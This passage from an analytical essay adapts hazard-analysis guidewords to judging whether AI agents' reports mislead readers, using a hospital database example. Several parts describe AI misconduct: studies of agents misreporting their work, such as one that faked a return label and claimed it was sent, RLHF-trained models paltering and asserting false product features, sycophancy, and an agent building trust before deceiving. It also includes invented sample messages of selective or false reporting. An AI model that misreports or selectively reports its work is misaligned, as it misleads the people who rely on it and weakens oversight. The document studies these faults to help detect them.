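Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a survey also called *AI Deception*, define a signal as deceptive only if it also benefits the sender, or could. The receiver must form a belief that conflicts with the sender's and act rationally on it, and the sender must stand to gain as a result. A reference invented by accident is therefore an error, but it counts as deception if the system produces such falsehoods consistently, produces them more often when they benefit the system, and changes what people do as a result. The survey sets intention aside, but its formal conditions refer to the sender's belief, so an analyst who applied them strictly would need to know what the model believes.

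In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) judge the statement itself, not the speaker's motive or the listener's reaction. They want AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. They think requiring honesty (asserting only what the system believes) would not be enough, because training might then reward a system for believing convenient falsehoods. They also decided against a standard based on harm, because investigators would have to trace events well beyond the statement and might miss victims who never noticed the deception.

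Evans and colleagues' standard catches "All 200 imports passed" if the agent had access to the test log, but not "All 120 adult records passed", which is true. They would also like AI systems not to mislead people with true statements, but they consider this broader goal too vague to enforce. Their narrower standard almost never requires a system to disclose anything.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, can count an omission as deceptive without considering the agent's motive. They gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated applications and compared each agent's report with a record of what it had seen and done. They class a report as deceptive if it materially misleads the user through a false claim, evasive wording or the omission of a fact that the agent already knew. They judge what an agent knew by what its tools had returned before it wrote the report, and they do not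 class an admission of failure as deceptive. In one task, an agent had to forward a return label for a cabinet but could not read the attachment. It wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, and reported that it had sent the printable label.

Two messages from the hospital show how much the choice of definition matters. In the first, the agent has the test log but makes one copying error and writes "All 200 imports passed." The second comes from an agent whose training rewarded approvals, and which regularly reports only the good results. It writes "All 120 adult records passed."

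| Test | The copying error | The selective report |
|---|---|---|
| Shkolnikov: intent to mislead | Not deception | Deception only if someone can show the intent |
| Park and colleagues: systematic false beliefs | Not deception | Deception |
| Chen and colleagues: false belief that benefits the sender | Not deception | Deception |
| Evans and colleagues: negligent falsehood | Violation | No violation |
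| Zhang and colleagues: report that misleads when compared with the record | Deception | Deception |
| Hazard analysis: belief that departs from the intended message | Hazard | Hazard |

### The case for testing the effect

The main advantage of an effect-based test is that analysts don't need to establish what a model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the beliefs of language models as unstable and far more dependent on context than those of people or animals. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) advises researchers to be cautious with the word "deception" unless they can show that a system misled someone while its internal representation of the facts was accurate. An analyst cannot show this from one message and a test log.

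The same problem arises with pressure. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) considers the view that manipulation is a kind of trickery, which requires an intention to trick. This view covers a fraudster who uses a chatbot, but not a chatbot that manipulates people without anyone having designed it to.

The usual objection is that effect-based definitions count honest mistakes as deception. *AI deception*, a philosophical paper on the website of Ruhr University Bochum, makes this point against behavioural definitions generally, arguing that a hallucination or an error in the training data can leave a user with a false belief, but neither seems to be deceit. This is a good objection to a definition of the word "deception", but it has little force against a list of hazards, because listing a hazard does not assign blame. In a HAZOP, for example, "reverse flow" records a deviation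 without blaming anyone for it. Even Shkolnikov accepts that the broad definition from Park and colleagues can be useful for classifying risks.

Careless reading is a harder problem. If the agent clearly reports the 12 failures and the manager skims past them, she ends up with a false belief even though the message may have been good. The analyst can't consider every possible misreading, so a reasonable limit is to ask what the reader named in the intended message would probably conclude, much as consumer law uses the standard of an average consumer. But if she usually reads such requests on her phone between meetings, skimming is foreseeable, and putting a warning in the fifth paragraph is a hazard.

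Evans and colleagues' worry about tracing damage is also less serious here, because a hazard analyst, unlike a regulator who wants to punish a falsehood, doesn't have to prove what it caused. The analyst only has to ask what a message could plausibly lead its reader to believe.

Leaving out intention does not make the judgements objective. Fogliato and colleagues had three AI models judge the same 120 conversations with GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 judged that 80 per cent complied with the rules on deception, while Grok 4.3 judged that 95 per cent did. GPT-5.5, judging its own conversations, came within two percentage points of Opus. But of the 36 conversations that Opus or GPT-5.5 flagged, both flagged only 10. Putting the intended message in writing might reduce such disagreement, but this is untested.

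Motives and mechanisms matter again in the fourth step of STPA, when the analyst asks why a hazard arose. Preventing another selective report, for instance, requires changing what the agent's training rewards, which would not prevent a copying error. Thormann (2026) argues that definitions of deception must take a system's internal mechanisms into account, because skilled deception may look exactly like honesty. A guideword list cannot detect an agent that tells the truth for months to gain the manager's trust, because its messages would pass every examination until it deceived the manager.

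### When the aims of a message conflict

The aims of an intended message may conflict. For example, the manager wants a short message but also needs all the relevant facts. Under the rule about errors that matter, the agent can drop any fact that would not change her decision. "Twelve of the 80 children's records failed to import, we don't know why, and waiting would take an hour of staff time" is brief and contains nearly everything she needs. The analyst should write down which aim takes priority. Otherwise, one colleague will mark a message as too long and another will mark the same message as incomplete.

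Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models in Dialogue*, offer a broader set of aims. They keep Grice's four groups of maxims and add two for conversations between people and AI:

- **Benevolence:** A response should not be insensitive, rude or harmful, and should not go along with harmful or unethical requests.
- **Transparency:** A response should make clear the limits of the speaker's knowledge, what the speaker can and cannot do, and any unwillingness to discuss a subject.

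Transparency would require the hospital agent to admit that it does not know why the 12 imports failed. But the maxim is about the speaker's own limits, and an agent could disclose all of them without mentioning the children's records. Benevolence partly covers pressure, which Grice's maxims leave out, since the threat to tell the director is at least rude. It may not cover "Everyone has worked so hard for tonight, and I know you won't let them down," because that sentence is courteous. A checker who looked only for rudeness and obvious harm might miss it.

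Benevolence can also conflict with candour. Suppose the manager has spent a year on the new database and tells the agent how much she hopes it is ready. A kind reply could easily mislead her. Park and colleagues count sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with people regardless of the facts, as a form of deception. The intended message can settle the conflict by letting warmth affect the tone but not what she is led to believe. The agent may acknowledge her disappointment, but she must still learn about the failures. Miehling and colleagues describe a similar tension between sounding natural and being transparent. Reminders such as "As an AI language model" tell users what they are talking to, but can frustrate people who want a straight answer. Miehling and colleagues do not claim that a good conversation must satisfy every maxim.

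Some facts are confidential, so an intended message should list what the agent may withhold and require the agent to be open about withholding it. In *Trilemma*, an agent acting for an employee called Alice tries to get her one task instead of another. Her real reason is private and involves harassment and a colleague called Bob. The agent could give another reason that is true but isn't her real one, which *Trilemma* counts as deceptive misdirection. It could avoid both disclosure and deception by replying that Alice prefers not to give her reasons.

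### The parameters of a message

Guidewords apply to one parameter at a time, so the analyst needs to divide the standard for the whole message into parameters. There seems to be no standard list of parameters for messages. Several candidates come from Fogliato and colleagues, who recognise that a system can convey a claim by asserting it, presupposing it, implying it or leaving something out, and can overstate the claim's certainty or source. SHARD adds timing, and the interruptions in the EHAZOP trial suggest frequency. The agent's request needs its own parameter because most pressure occurs there. The table combines these into eight parameters and gives the intended value of each for the hospital.

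| Parameter | Question | Intended value in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | Which claims does the agent make outright? | 188 of 200 imports passed, and all 12 failures were among the 80 children's records |
| Implication | What will the reader infer? | The children's records are not yet safe to move |
| Selection | Which facts appear, and which stand out? | The failures are at least as prominent as the overall pass rate |
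| Confidence | How sure does the agent sound? | Certain of the test counts, unsure of the cause |
| Authority | Whose word or what evidence supports the claims? | The test log, which the manager can open |
| Timing | When does the message arrive? | After the tests and before the decision |
| Frequency | How often does the agent send it? | Once, and again only if something changes |
| Request | What does the agent ask for, and what follows a refusal? | A free choice between the four options, with one hour of staff time as the only cost of waiting |

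The parameters overlap, because what an agent selects affects what the reader infers. The analyst should still judge them one at a time, though this is hard. Miehling and colleagues used three language models to label 1,000 conversations against twelve requirements drawn from their maxims, and had people label 50 of the conversations for comparison. In one conversation, a user asked which wires to cut to damage a car engine, and the assistant explained. Llama 3 70B labelled the answer as off topic, although it directly addressed the question, and its justification was that the advice might be harmful. A person who disliked the hospital agent's pushy request could make the same kind of mistake and mark down its figures, even if they were all correct.

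## Guidewords for false statements and for true statements that mislead

The analyst could, for example, apply a working list of sixteen guidewords to these parameters. The first eight deal with false beliefs: NOT SENT, FALSE, IMPLIES FALSE, PART ONLY, BURIED, OFF THE POINT, UNCLEAR and MISATTRIBUTED. They separate problems that SHARD mostly groups under the single word VALUE, and several apply to messages in which every sentence is true. Each word is based on either the older guideword lists or research on how people deceive each other.

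### Deception as a broken maxim

The nearest thing to a ready-made set of words comes from the communication researcher Steven McCornack. His Information Manipulation Theory (IMT) of 1992 sorts deceptive messages according to which of Grice's maxims the speaker breaks. Gilbert (2012), in *I Never Said That!*, gives the types their everyday names:

- Falsification breaks the maxim of Quality. The speaker says something that she believes is false.
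- Omission breaks Quantity. She leaves out sensitive information.
- Misdirection breaks Relation. She leads the conversation away from the subject.
- Equivocation breaks Manner. She words the message so vaguely that the facts are hard to make out.

People often break maxims harmlessly, as the man with the milk did, so McCornack adds that a deceiver breaks them covertly. Gilbert illustrates the difference with a student who says that a class makes her sick. If she and her friend both know that she is exaggerating, he isn't misled. But if she says it to get out of going and he believes that she is ill, she has deceived him.

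McCornack and four colleagues tested the theory in the same year. Participants read about a situation, then read a message that was either honest or broke one of the four maxims, and rated how honest it was. They judged falsification the least honest, then misdirection, then equivocation, and rated omission closest to the honest message.

All the situations in that experiment involved infidelity. Hubbell (1997), in *Sex and Gender Differences*, tested another kind of situation and found the same order among both men and women. McCornack supervised that thesis, so it isn't a fully independent check. Gilbert reports that later tests also found the same order, but with largely the same method. Other designs have given somewhat different results. In a 2009 experiment by Rycyna, Champion and Kelly, which Gilbert describes, the researchers' accomplices deceived participants about their weight.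 Participants disliked those who lied outright or kept quiet, but warmed to those who equivocated. Culture may matter too. *The influence of culture on consumer perceptions of deceptiveness* reports a survey in which 400 Chinese and 400 Canadian consumers judged four scenarios about insurance fraud. Consumers in individualistic cultures perceived more deceptiveness than those in collectivistic cultures.

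Gilbert's own experiment shows how hard it is to write a message with exactly one fault. Each of 167 students read one of two scenarios and one of the five messages written for it. Gilbert also asked them to rate, on a seven-point scale, how guilty they would feel if they had sent the message. The falsified messages scored 5.51 on average, but the honest ones scored 5.84. Gilbert calls this result curious and discusses whether the messages failed to work as intended. Analysts are likely to have similar trouble sorting real messages by type.

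The ratings also aren't what a hazard analyst needs, because they measure how dishonest a message looked to participants who knew all the facts. The hospital manager doesn't know the facts, and the analyst needs to know how wrong her beliefs will be. An omission may look almost honest and still harm her as much as a lie. If anything, looking almost honest is a reason to give omission its own guideword, since a reviewer may be inclined to let it pass.

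### Whether a broken maxim is enough

Jacobs, Dawson and Brashers (1996), in *Information Manipulation Theory*, argued that IMT leaves out the listener's false inference. Suppose the agent reports only the adult records, but the manager is waiting for the complete test log and draws no conclusion until it arrives. The agent has broken the maxim of Quantity, perhaps covertly, but the manager holds no false belief. Apart from outright falsehoods, a broken maxim deceives a listener only if she draws a false inference from it. Jacobs et al. therefore proposed that deceivers arrange information to produce false implicatures.

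Jacobs and colleagues also repeated McCornack's studies, with added checks on whether the violations were really covert and whether each message broke the maxim it was supposed to break. They reported that none of the results agreed with IMT's predictions and that all of them supported the account based on implicature.

McCornack and colleagues (1996) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Speaking of Information Manipulation*, which maintained that IMT is consistent with Grice. As Gilbert summarises their argument, the theory was about how deceivers construct messages and was never presented as an account of how listeners interpret them. They took the critics to hold that deception comes solely from false implicatures of Quality, which concern the truth of what the speaker says. When they reanalysed the critics' data, they found that the data did not fit this premise.

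The exchange did not settle which theory is better, but an analyst can use parts of both. Jacobs and colleagues are right that the hazard is the reader's false belief. McCornack's types give the analyst a better idea of where to look in the text and how to repair it than "the reader draws a false inference" does. For example, an analyst who finds an omission knows to restore the missing fact.

The working list therefore has one guideword, IMPLIES FALSE, for any true statement from which the reader will probably infer something false. Weissman and Terkourafi (2018), in *Are false implicatures lies?*, call such cases false implicatures. Four more guidewords, PART ONLY, BURIED, OFF THE POINT and UNCLEAR, name the usual ways of causing a false belief. When one of the four fits, the analyst records it together with the false belief it leads to, and uses IMPLIES FALSE only when none of them fits.

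### What happens to the reader's belief

In *The Intent to Deceive* (1977), the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan classify deception by its effect on the victim's beliefs rather than by the wording of the message. The victim may gain a false belief, keep a false belief, lose a true belief or never gain a true belief. The deceiver may cause each of these outcomes by an act or allow it by an omission, which makes eight forms of deception.

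In the hospital case, the false belief is that the children's records will import safely. The examples below are invented.

| Change in the manager's belief | The agent causes it | The agent allows it |
|---|---|---|
| She gains the false belief | It writes, "All 200 imports passed" | A salesman tells her so in an email that the agent also receives, and it does not correct him |
| She keeps the false belief | She assumes that the tests went well, and it tells her that all 120 adult records passed | She mentions her assumption, and it does not respond |
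| She loses the true belief | She has heard about the failures, and it tells her that a technician has fixed them | The technician wrongly tells her that he has fixed them, and it keeps quiet |
| She never gains the true belief | It deletes the failures from the log before she opens it | It has the results but sends no report |

These eight forms may not cover every kind of deception, but they show two things that a list based on wording would miss.

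A message can do harm without changing anyone's mind. If the manager already thinks that the tests went well, "All 120 adult records passed" gives her no new false belief, but it removes her last reason to ask. An analyst who compared her beliefs before and after the message would find no difference, so the analyst should instead compare the actual message with the intended one.

The other is that the faults in the last column leave no text to examine, so an analyst can't find them by reading the agent's messages. Instead, the analyst applies NOT SENT to occasions, listing the points at which the manager makes a decision or says something mistaken and asking what the agent should have told her by each one.

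### The eight guidewords

The table gives a meaning for each word, the question an analyst would ask, and the source from which the word comes.

| Guideword | Meaning | Question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT SENT | No message on the matter reaches the reader before she decides | What should the agent have told her by now? | SHARD's OMISSION and LATE; STPA's "not given" |
| FALSE | The message contains an assertion that the evidence contradicts | Which assertions conflict with the test log? | Grice's maxim of Quality; SHARD's VALUE |
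| IMPLIES FALSE | The assertions are true, but the reader will probably infer something false | What will she conclude that the agent has not written? | Grice's theory of implicature |
| PART ONLY | The message leaves out a fact that would change her decision | Which warranted belief does nothing in the message support? | Quantity; HAZOP's PART OF |
| BURIED | The fact is there, but the reader will probably miss it | What will she notice if she reads as she usually does? | Manner; the data properties priority and clarity |
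| OFF THE POINT | The message deals with something other than what she needs to know | Which part helps her to decide, and what is the rest for? | Relation |
| UNCLEAR | She will be unable to tell what the message means, or will probably choose the wrong meaning | In what ways could she read this, and which of them are wrong? | Manner; TRACEr's unclear information |
| MISATTRIBUTED | The message credits a claim to a source that did not make or support it | Would the named source confirm the claim? | Quality's demand for evidence; the data property traceability; the rule on sources from Fogliato and colleagues |

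FALSE does not cover every unsupported claim. If the agent wrote that a faulty date format had caused the failures, nothing in the log would show that the claim is false, because the log doesn't record a cause. The problem would be overstated certainty, which needs its own guidewords.

Each guideword also needs an example of an acceptable message that resembles the fault. Almost every message leaves something out, so an analyst with only the definitions could object to almost any message. In the examples below, all 200 imports ran on a separate test server.

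| Guideword | Faulty message to the manager | Nearest legitimate message |
|---|---|---|
| NOT SENT | The agent has the results but lets her approve the switch without a report | The agent repeats the tests, gets the same results, and does not report them again |
| FALSE | "All 200 imports passed." | "All 200 imports have finished. Twelve of the 80 children's records failed." |
| IMPLIES FALSE | "Twelve of the 80 children's records failed on the test server." | "Twelve of the 80 children's records failed on the test server, and the live server may do no better." |
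| PART ONLY | "All 120 adult records passed." | The same sentence, sent to the head of a clinic that treats only adults |
| BURIED | A six-page report that first mentions the failures on page five | A report that begins with the failures and has the error messages on page five |
| OFF THE POINT | She asks about the children's records, and the agent describes the new appointment screen | She asks about the children's records, and the agent replies, "I would not switch tonight." |
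| UNCLEAR | "Some records may need attention." | "More children's records would probably fail, but we cannot tell which ones." |
| MISATTRIBUTED | "According to the test log, a faulty date format caused the failures." | "I suspect a faulty date format, but the test log gives no cause." |

The two messages for PART ONLY are identical, so an analyst can use this guideword only after writing down who the reader is. Similarly, an analyst needs to know the evidence to use UNCLEAR. Both of its messages are vague, but the legitimate one is only as vague as current knowledge requires.

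The example for IMPLIES FALSE misleads by adding a detail. The manager may wonder why the agent mentions the test server and conclude that the server caused the failures. *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions* (Dale and Reiter, 1994) describes this risk in computer-generated text. Its example is a request to sit by "the brown wooden table" in a room with only one table. The description is accurate, but the listener may think that the colour and material matter, since she could have found the table without them. Dale and Reiter therefore want a program to produce descriptions that identify the object without leading to false implicatures. They accept "Sit by the newly painted table" if the speaker adds the detail so that the listener will infer that she should keep her elbows off the table.

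This is why adding more text is not always the right repair for PART ONLY. A longer message can contain more details that a reader will take as significant, and it can make a crucial fact easier to miss. BURIED and PART ONLY also need different repairs. If the failures are missing, the agent should add them, but if they are on page five, it should move them forward or cut the pages before them.

The legitimate reply "I would not switch tonight" resembles OFF THE POINT because it does not literally answer the question about children's records. But like the reply about the supermarket, it leads the listener to a true conclusion. A description of the appointment screen gives her no information about the records, and she may assume that she would have heard about any problem. Since neither reply is on the subject of her question, the analyst has to judge them by what she will believe afterwards.

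Correcting a FALSE message may not undo the damage. *The Implications of Corrections* discusses an earlier finding that people kept using information to answer questions even though they knew it was inaccurate. The paper suggests this may be partly because people expect speakers to mention only what is true and relevant. When someone asserts something and then denies it, listeners may look for an interpretation under which it was worth mentioning. If the agent writes "All 200 imports passed" and withdraws it an hour later, the manager may still feel that the tests went rather well. The analyst should therefore list the original message as a hazard even if the agent always corrects itself.

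The guidewords overlap. "Some records may need attention" is unclear, and it also omits the number of failures. "According to the test log" makes a false statement about the log, so FALSE could be used for it if necessary. MISATTRIBUTED is still useful as a separate guideword because an agent can misattribute a correct claim. If the agent writes "The head of IT has confirmed that 188 imports passed" when she has confirmed nothing, the figure is right, but the manager will be less likely to check it. When two guidewords fit, the analyst can record both, as long as the entry includes a way to repair the message.

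The guidewords are also divided unevenly among the parameters. FALSE and UNCLEAR apply to assertion, IMPLIES FALSE to implication, MISATTRIBUTED to authority, and NOT SENT mainly to timing. Selection has the most guidewords (PART ONLY, BURIED and OFF THE POINT) because a writer can make several kinds of selection error even when every fact is correct.

### What one omission does to an estimate

How far PART ONLY can mislead someone is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the manager wants to estimate the chance that a record will fail to import. Before she sees any results, she treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If she then learns that *f* out of *n* imports failed, her expected failure rate for the next record is

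(*f* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

The formula works as if she had seen one failure and one pass before the tests began. It gives a different answer for each way of reporting the same tests.

| What the agent tells her | Failures | Imports | Expected failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adult records only | 0 | 120 | 1/122, or about 0.8% |
| The total for all records | 12 | 200 | 13/202, or about 6.4% |
| The children's records separately | 12 | 80 | 13/82, or about 15.9% |

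If the manager hears only about the adult records and takes them as typical, she will expect a failure rate of about 0.8 per cent for children too. The results for children suggest a rate about nineteen times as high. Out of 1,000 children's records, she will expect to lose about 8, but the results suggest the hospital would lose about 159.

The omission also makes her more confident in the wrong answer. After seeing 120 passes and no failures, she would put the probability that more than one record in twenty will fail at 0.95 to the power of 121, or roughly 1 in 500. She would have little reason to ask for more tests, even though the tests the agent left out had already shown a failure rate three times as high as one in twenty.

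These figures depend on her taking the adult records as typical. If she knew that children's records had a different format, she would realise that she could learn little about them from the adult results. A uniform prior is also rather pessimistic about software. Suppose she instead starts by expecting one failure in ten, as if she had seen one failure and nine passes. The gap hardly changes, because the adult results then give 1/130 (about 0.8 per cent) and the children's results give 13/90 (about 14.4 per cent).

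The middle row also matters because the agent could report the full total and still mislead her. "In all, 188 of the 200 imports passed" covers every test, but it leads her to expect a failure rate for children of 6.4 per cent, well under half of what the separate results suggest. Since a breakdown by age would change her decision, leaving it out also falls under PART ONLY. An analyst who checked only whether the total was complete would miss the omission.

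### How people use true statements to mislead

People who want to mislead someone have good reasons to use true statements. Vrij and colleagues (2026), who study the detection of lies in police interviews, note that liars like to stay close to the truth and that a lie by omission can consist entirely of true statements. Such a lie is hard to detect from what the person says. An investigator with independent evidence, such as a witness or camera footage, has a better chance. The test log provides such evidence for an AI agent's report, so an analyst who has only the report is less likely to detect a lie of this kind.

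In *Artful Paltering* (2017), Todd Rogers and colleagues studied paltering, the active use of true statements to create a false impression. They distinguish it from lying by omission, in which someone fails to mention a relevant fact. In two pilot studies and six experiments, mainly about negotiation, they found that paltering is common in negotiations and that many negotiators prefer it to stating a falsehood. Negotiators who paltered tended to get better terms than honest ones, but they also ran a greater risk of failed talks and damaged reputations.

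People who paltered thought mainly about the truth of their statements, while the people they misled thought about the false impression. Those who were misled judged paltering especially harshly when it answered a direct question. If the manager asks how the tests went and the agent replies that all 120 adult records passed, she is likely to feel deceived when she learns the rest of the results, but a developer who checks the reply against the log may see nothing wrong with it. An analyst should therefore not leave judging whether a reply misleads to whoever built the agent.

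How often people use each method is less certain. Macmillan's *Deception*, a page from a communication textbook that cites McCornack, reports that concealment is more frequent than all other forms of deception combined. In *Mapping the Information Flow Within Deceptive Messages* (2026), Morrison and colleagues describe the first formal test of IMT2, a revised version of McCornack's theory. They collected deceptive messages at two institutions and divided them into units of information. Of the other three maxims, speakers violated Quality most often, then Manner, then Relation, as the researchers had predicted. Speakers were also more likely to falsify information that was more problematic in the situation.

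These results are consistent, because the predicted ranking leaves Quantity out. They suggest that an analyst with little time should try PART ONLY and FALSE before UNCLEAR and OFF THE POINT. But that order is based on results from people, who may find it harder than a language model does to change the subject smoothly.

### Misleading truths from language models

The most detailed evidence that language models produce these faults comes from Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech that is indifferent to whether it is true. They look for four forms of it:

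- Paltering uses partial truths to mislead, as when an assistant praises an investment fund's past returns and omits its high risks.
- Unverified claims are confident assertions without evidence.
- Weasel words are vague phrases such as "many experts say", which sound authoritative but commit the speaker to nothing.
- Empty rhetoric is fluent and persuasive but has no real content.

Their main experiment tested the effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. They simulated a shop where the customer can see only the prices and has to ask an AI assistant about everything else. The assistant either knew that the cheapest of three products had the feature the customer wanted, knew that it did not, or had no information either way. Each of these three conditions had 1,200 scenarios.

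Before RLHF, Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature in 11.8 per cent of cases in which it had information that this was untrue. After RLHF aimed at customer satisfaction, it did so in 67.9 per cent. When the model had no information, the rate rose from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent. The model did not seem to have become more confused about the facts, since its answers to separate multiple-choice questions still reflected them, but what it told the customer had diverged from those answers.

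Liang and colleagues measure this separation with a "Bullshit Index", defined as 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between the probability that the model internally assigns to each statement and whether it claims that the statement is true. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 to four statements. If it claims that the first two are true and the last two false, the correlation is 1 and the index is 0. If it claims the opposite, the correlation is −1 and the index is again 0, because the claims still depend on the probabilities even though they contradict them. If it claims that only one likely statement and one unlikely statement are true, the correlation is 0 and the index is 1. The index rose by about 0.29 after RLHF.

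The index treats the probability of a model's first answer token as the model's belief, which is a rough measure because such beliefs can be unstable. It also doesn't detect true statements that mislead. An agent that privately gives a high probability to "All 120 adult records passed", and says so, gets a perfect score even if the statement misleads. An analyst therefore needs the four forms as well as the index, and PART ONLY as well as FALSE.

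The researchers counted the forms by having another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, label the assistant's answers. They then estimated the change in how well customers' decisions turned out when an answer contained one form and the other three stayed the same. Negative numbers in the table mean a worse outcome for the customer. The forms match the guidewords only approximately.

| Form | Nearest guideword | Rise in frequency after RLHF | Effect on outcome before RLHF | Effect on outcome after RLHF |
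|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paltering | PART ONLY or IMPLIES FALSE | 57.8% | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | A guideword for confidence | 55.6% | −0.58 | −0.53 |
| Empty rhetoric | OFF THE POINT | 39.8% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Weasel words | UNCLEAR or MISATTRIBUTED | 26.8% | −0.15 | 0.04 |

Paltering became more frequent and nearly twice as harmful, which made it clearly the worst form on the list. In the IMT experiments, however, people rated omission as the least dishonest kind of deception. An analyst who ranked hazards by how dishonest they look would therefore put PART ONLY near the bottom, and on these figures that would be a serious mistake. Customers of the same retrained model gave more than 80 per cent of its answers the top score for satisfaction, a 48 per cent increase, so user ratings evidently can't replace checking messages against the facts.

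The shop results may not generalise far. The training rewarded immediate satisfaction in a setting where the customer could check almost nothing. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant, RLHF increased paltering by only about 7.9 per cent. The link between paltering and bad purchases in the shop is also a statistical association, which does not prove that paltering caused them.

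People also disagree about what counts as an instance. In two studies with 1,200 and 300 participants, agreement on the labels ranged from 0.03 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The labelling model matched the majority in 70 to 90 per cent of cases, and in every case where at least four-fifths of participants agreed.

When the researchers told assistants to serve both the user and an institution with interests of its own, all four forms became more common. GPT-4o mini, for example, paltered 9.7 per cent more and made 26.1 per cent more unverified claims. A supplier's agent that has to inform the manager and also win her approval is in the same position. Asking models to reason step by step before they answered consistently increased paltering and empty rhetoric, so an analyst should not treat visible reasoning as a safeguard against misleading truths.

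The models in these tests include Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which their developers have long since replaced, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for current systems. The more lasting finding is that training and conflicts of interest can push a model towards telling the truth selectively. Newer research such as Zhang and colleagues' *AgentDecept* raises the same concern about agents that report on their own work.

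The ability to see what a sentence implies could also help the analyst. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 22 language models could explain why a speaker would choose one of two replies with much the same literal meaning. In one example, a colleague asks a man whether he is going to the gym, and he replies by asking whether he ever does anything else on a Friday. GPT-4.1 marked the explanations out of ten. Models with seven or eight billion parameters averaged around 6 after basic training, and generally reached 8 or more after further training on human preferences. The paper did not study deception, and a model that can explain what a reply implies will not necessarily use implication to mislead anyone. But an analyst who is unsure how to answer the question for IMPLIES FALSE could give a separate model the agent's message and a description of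 the manager, ask what the manager would conclude, and compare the answer with the intended message.

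## Guidewords for too much and too little confidence

The working list has two guidewords for misplaced confidence, TOO SURE and TOO UNSURE. TOO SURE applies, for example, when an agent blames the failed imports on a faulty date format but can only suspect that cause. The two guidewords are the closest equivalents of HAZOP's MORE and LESS, because confidence is a quantity that an analyst can express as a percentage and compare with results.

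| Guideword | Meaning | Question | Faulty message | Nearest legitimate message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOO SURE | The reader will probably be more confident of a claim than the evidence warrants | How sure will she be, and what supports that? | "A faulty date format caused the failures." | "Twelve of the 80 children's records failed." |
| TOO UNSURE | The reader will probably be less confident of a claim than the evidence warrants | Which established fact sounds doubtful here? | "There may have been some issues with children's records." | "We do not yet know why they failed." |

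An invented or borrowed authority can also make a claim sound more certain, but MISATTRIBUTED already covers that.

### Warranted, expressed and received confidence

An analyst who uses these guidewords has to keep three quantities apart:

- Warranted confidence is how sure someone should be, given the evidence.
- Expressed confidence is how sure the wording sounds.
- Received confidence is how sure the reader is after reading.

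Suppose a technician changes the import software, and 17 of the last 20 similar fixes worked. That record warrants about 85 per cent confidence in the new fix. If the agent writes "The fix will work", it expresses more confidence than the evidence warrants. "The fix will probably work" is fair, but a manager who reads it after two pages of technical explanation may still come away nearly certain. Both messages are hazards, because received confidence exceeds warranted confidence. The analyst can use expressed confidence to decide what to repair. The first message needs different wording, while the second may need a figure or a shorter explanation.

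A speaker is well calibrated if about 80 per cent of the claims she makes with 80 per cent confidence turn out to be true, and likewise at other levels. A single outcome shows little about calibration. If an agent says "The fix will work" on weak evidence, the message is too confident even if the fix works. The analyst therefore has to judge a single message by the evidence behind it, and needs many messages to judge an agent's calibration.

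ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, use two measures that suit this purpose. The calibration gap is the average stated confidence minus the proportion of correct answers. The Brier score is

(1/*n*) Σ (*p* − *y*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. If an agent gives each of ten fixes a 90 per cent chance and six of them work, the gap is 30 points and the Brier score is 0.33. It would have scored 0.25 by saying 50 per cent every time.

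An agent that said 60 per cent every time would have no gap, but the manager could not tell which fixes to distrust. Researchers use the term discrimination for how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. They often measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer comes with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

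### When misplaced confidence changes the decision

Suppose a failed switch would use up 20 hours of the hospital's staff time, and waiting one evening to test the fix properly would use up 1 hour. If *p* is the chance that the fix works, approving tonight uses up 20 × (1 − *p*) hours on average, which is less than 1 hour only if *p* is above 95 per cent.

| Confidence in the fix | Average cost of approving | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
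|---|---|---|---|
| 85% (warranted) | 3 hours | 1 hour | Wait |
| 99% (received) | 0.2 hours | 1 hour | Approve |

A message that leaves the manager 99 per cent sure therefore leads her to approve when she should wait, even though she reasons correctly from that wrong figure. The hospital loses 2 hours on average as a result.

The size of the error matters less than whether it moves the reader's confidence across the threshold. If the message had left her 94 per cent sure, she would still have waited. The threshold depends on the consequences of each choice. If a failure would take 200 hours to put right, she should approve only above 99.5 per cent, and even a well-founded 99 per cent would not be enough. The analyst should write down these consequences with the intended message, since wording that is harmless for one decision may be dangerous for another.

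Underconfidence does less harm in this case, because waiting unnecessarily wastes at most an hour, whereas a bad approval can waste many. If new tests justified 98 per cent confidence but an underconfident message left her only 90 per cent sure, she would wait and lose 1 hour, when approving would have lost her an average of 0.4 hours.

### How readers judge an answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured the difference between a model's confidence in its answers and readers' confidence in them. They took the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. To measure readers' confidence, they showed 301 people 40 questions each, with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o but no figure for the model's confidence, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct.

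Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with discrimination scores of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure, so they contained useful information about the models' reliability that was missing from the explanations.

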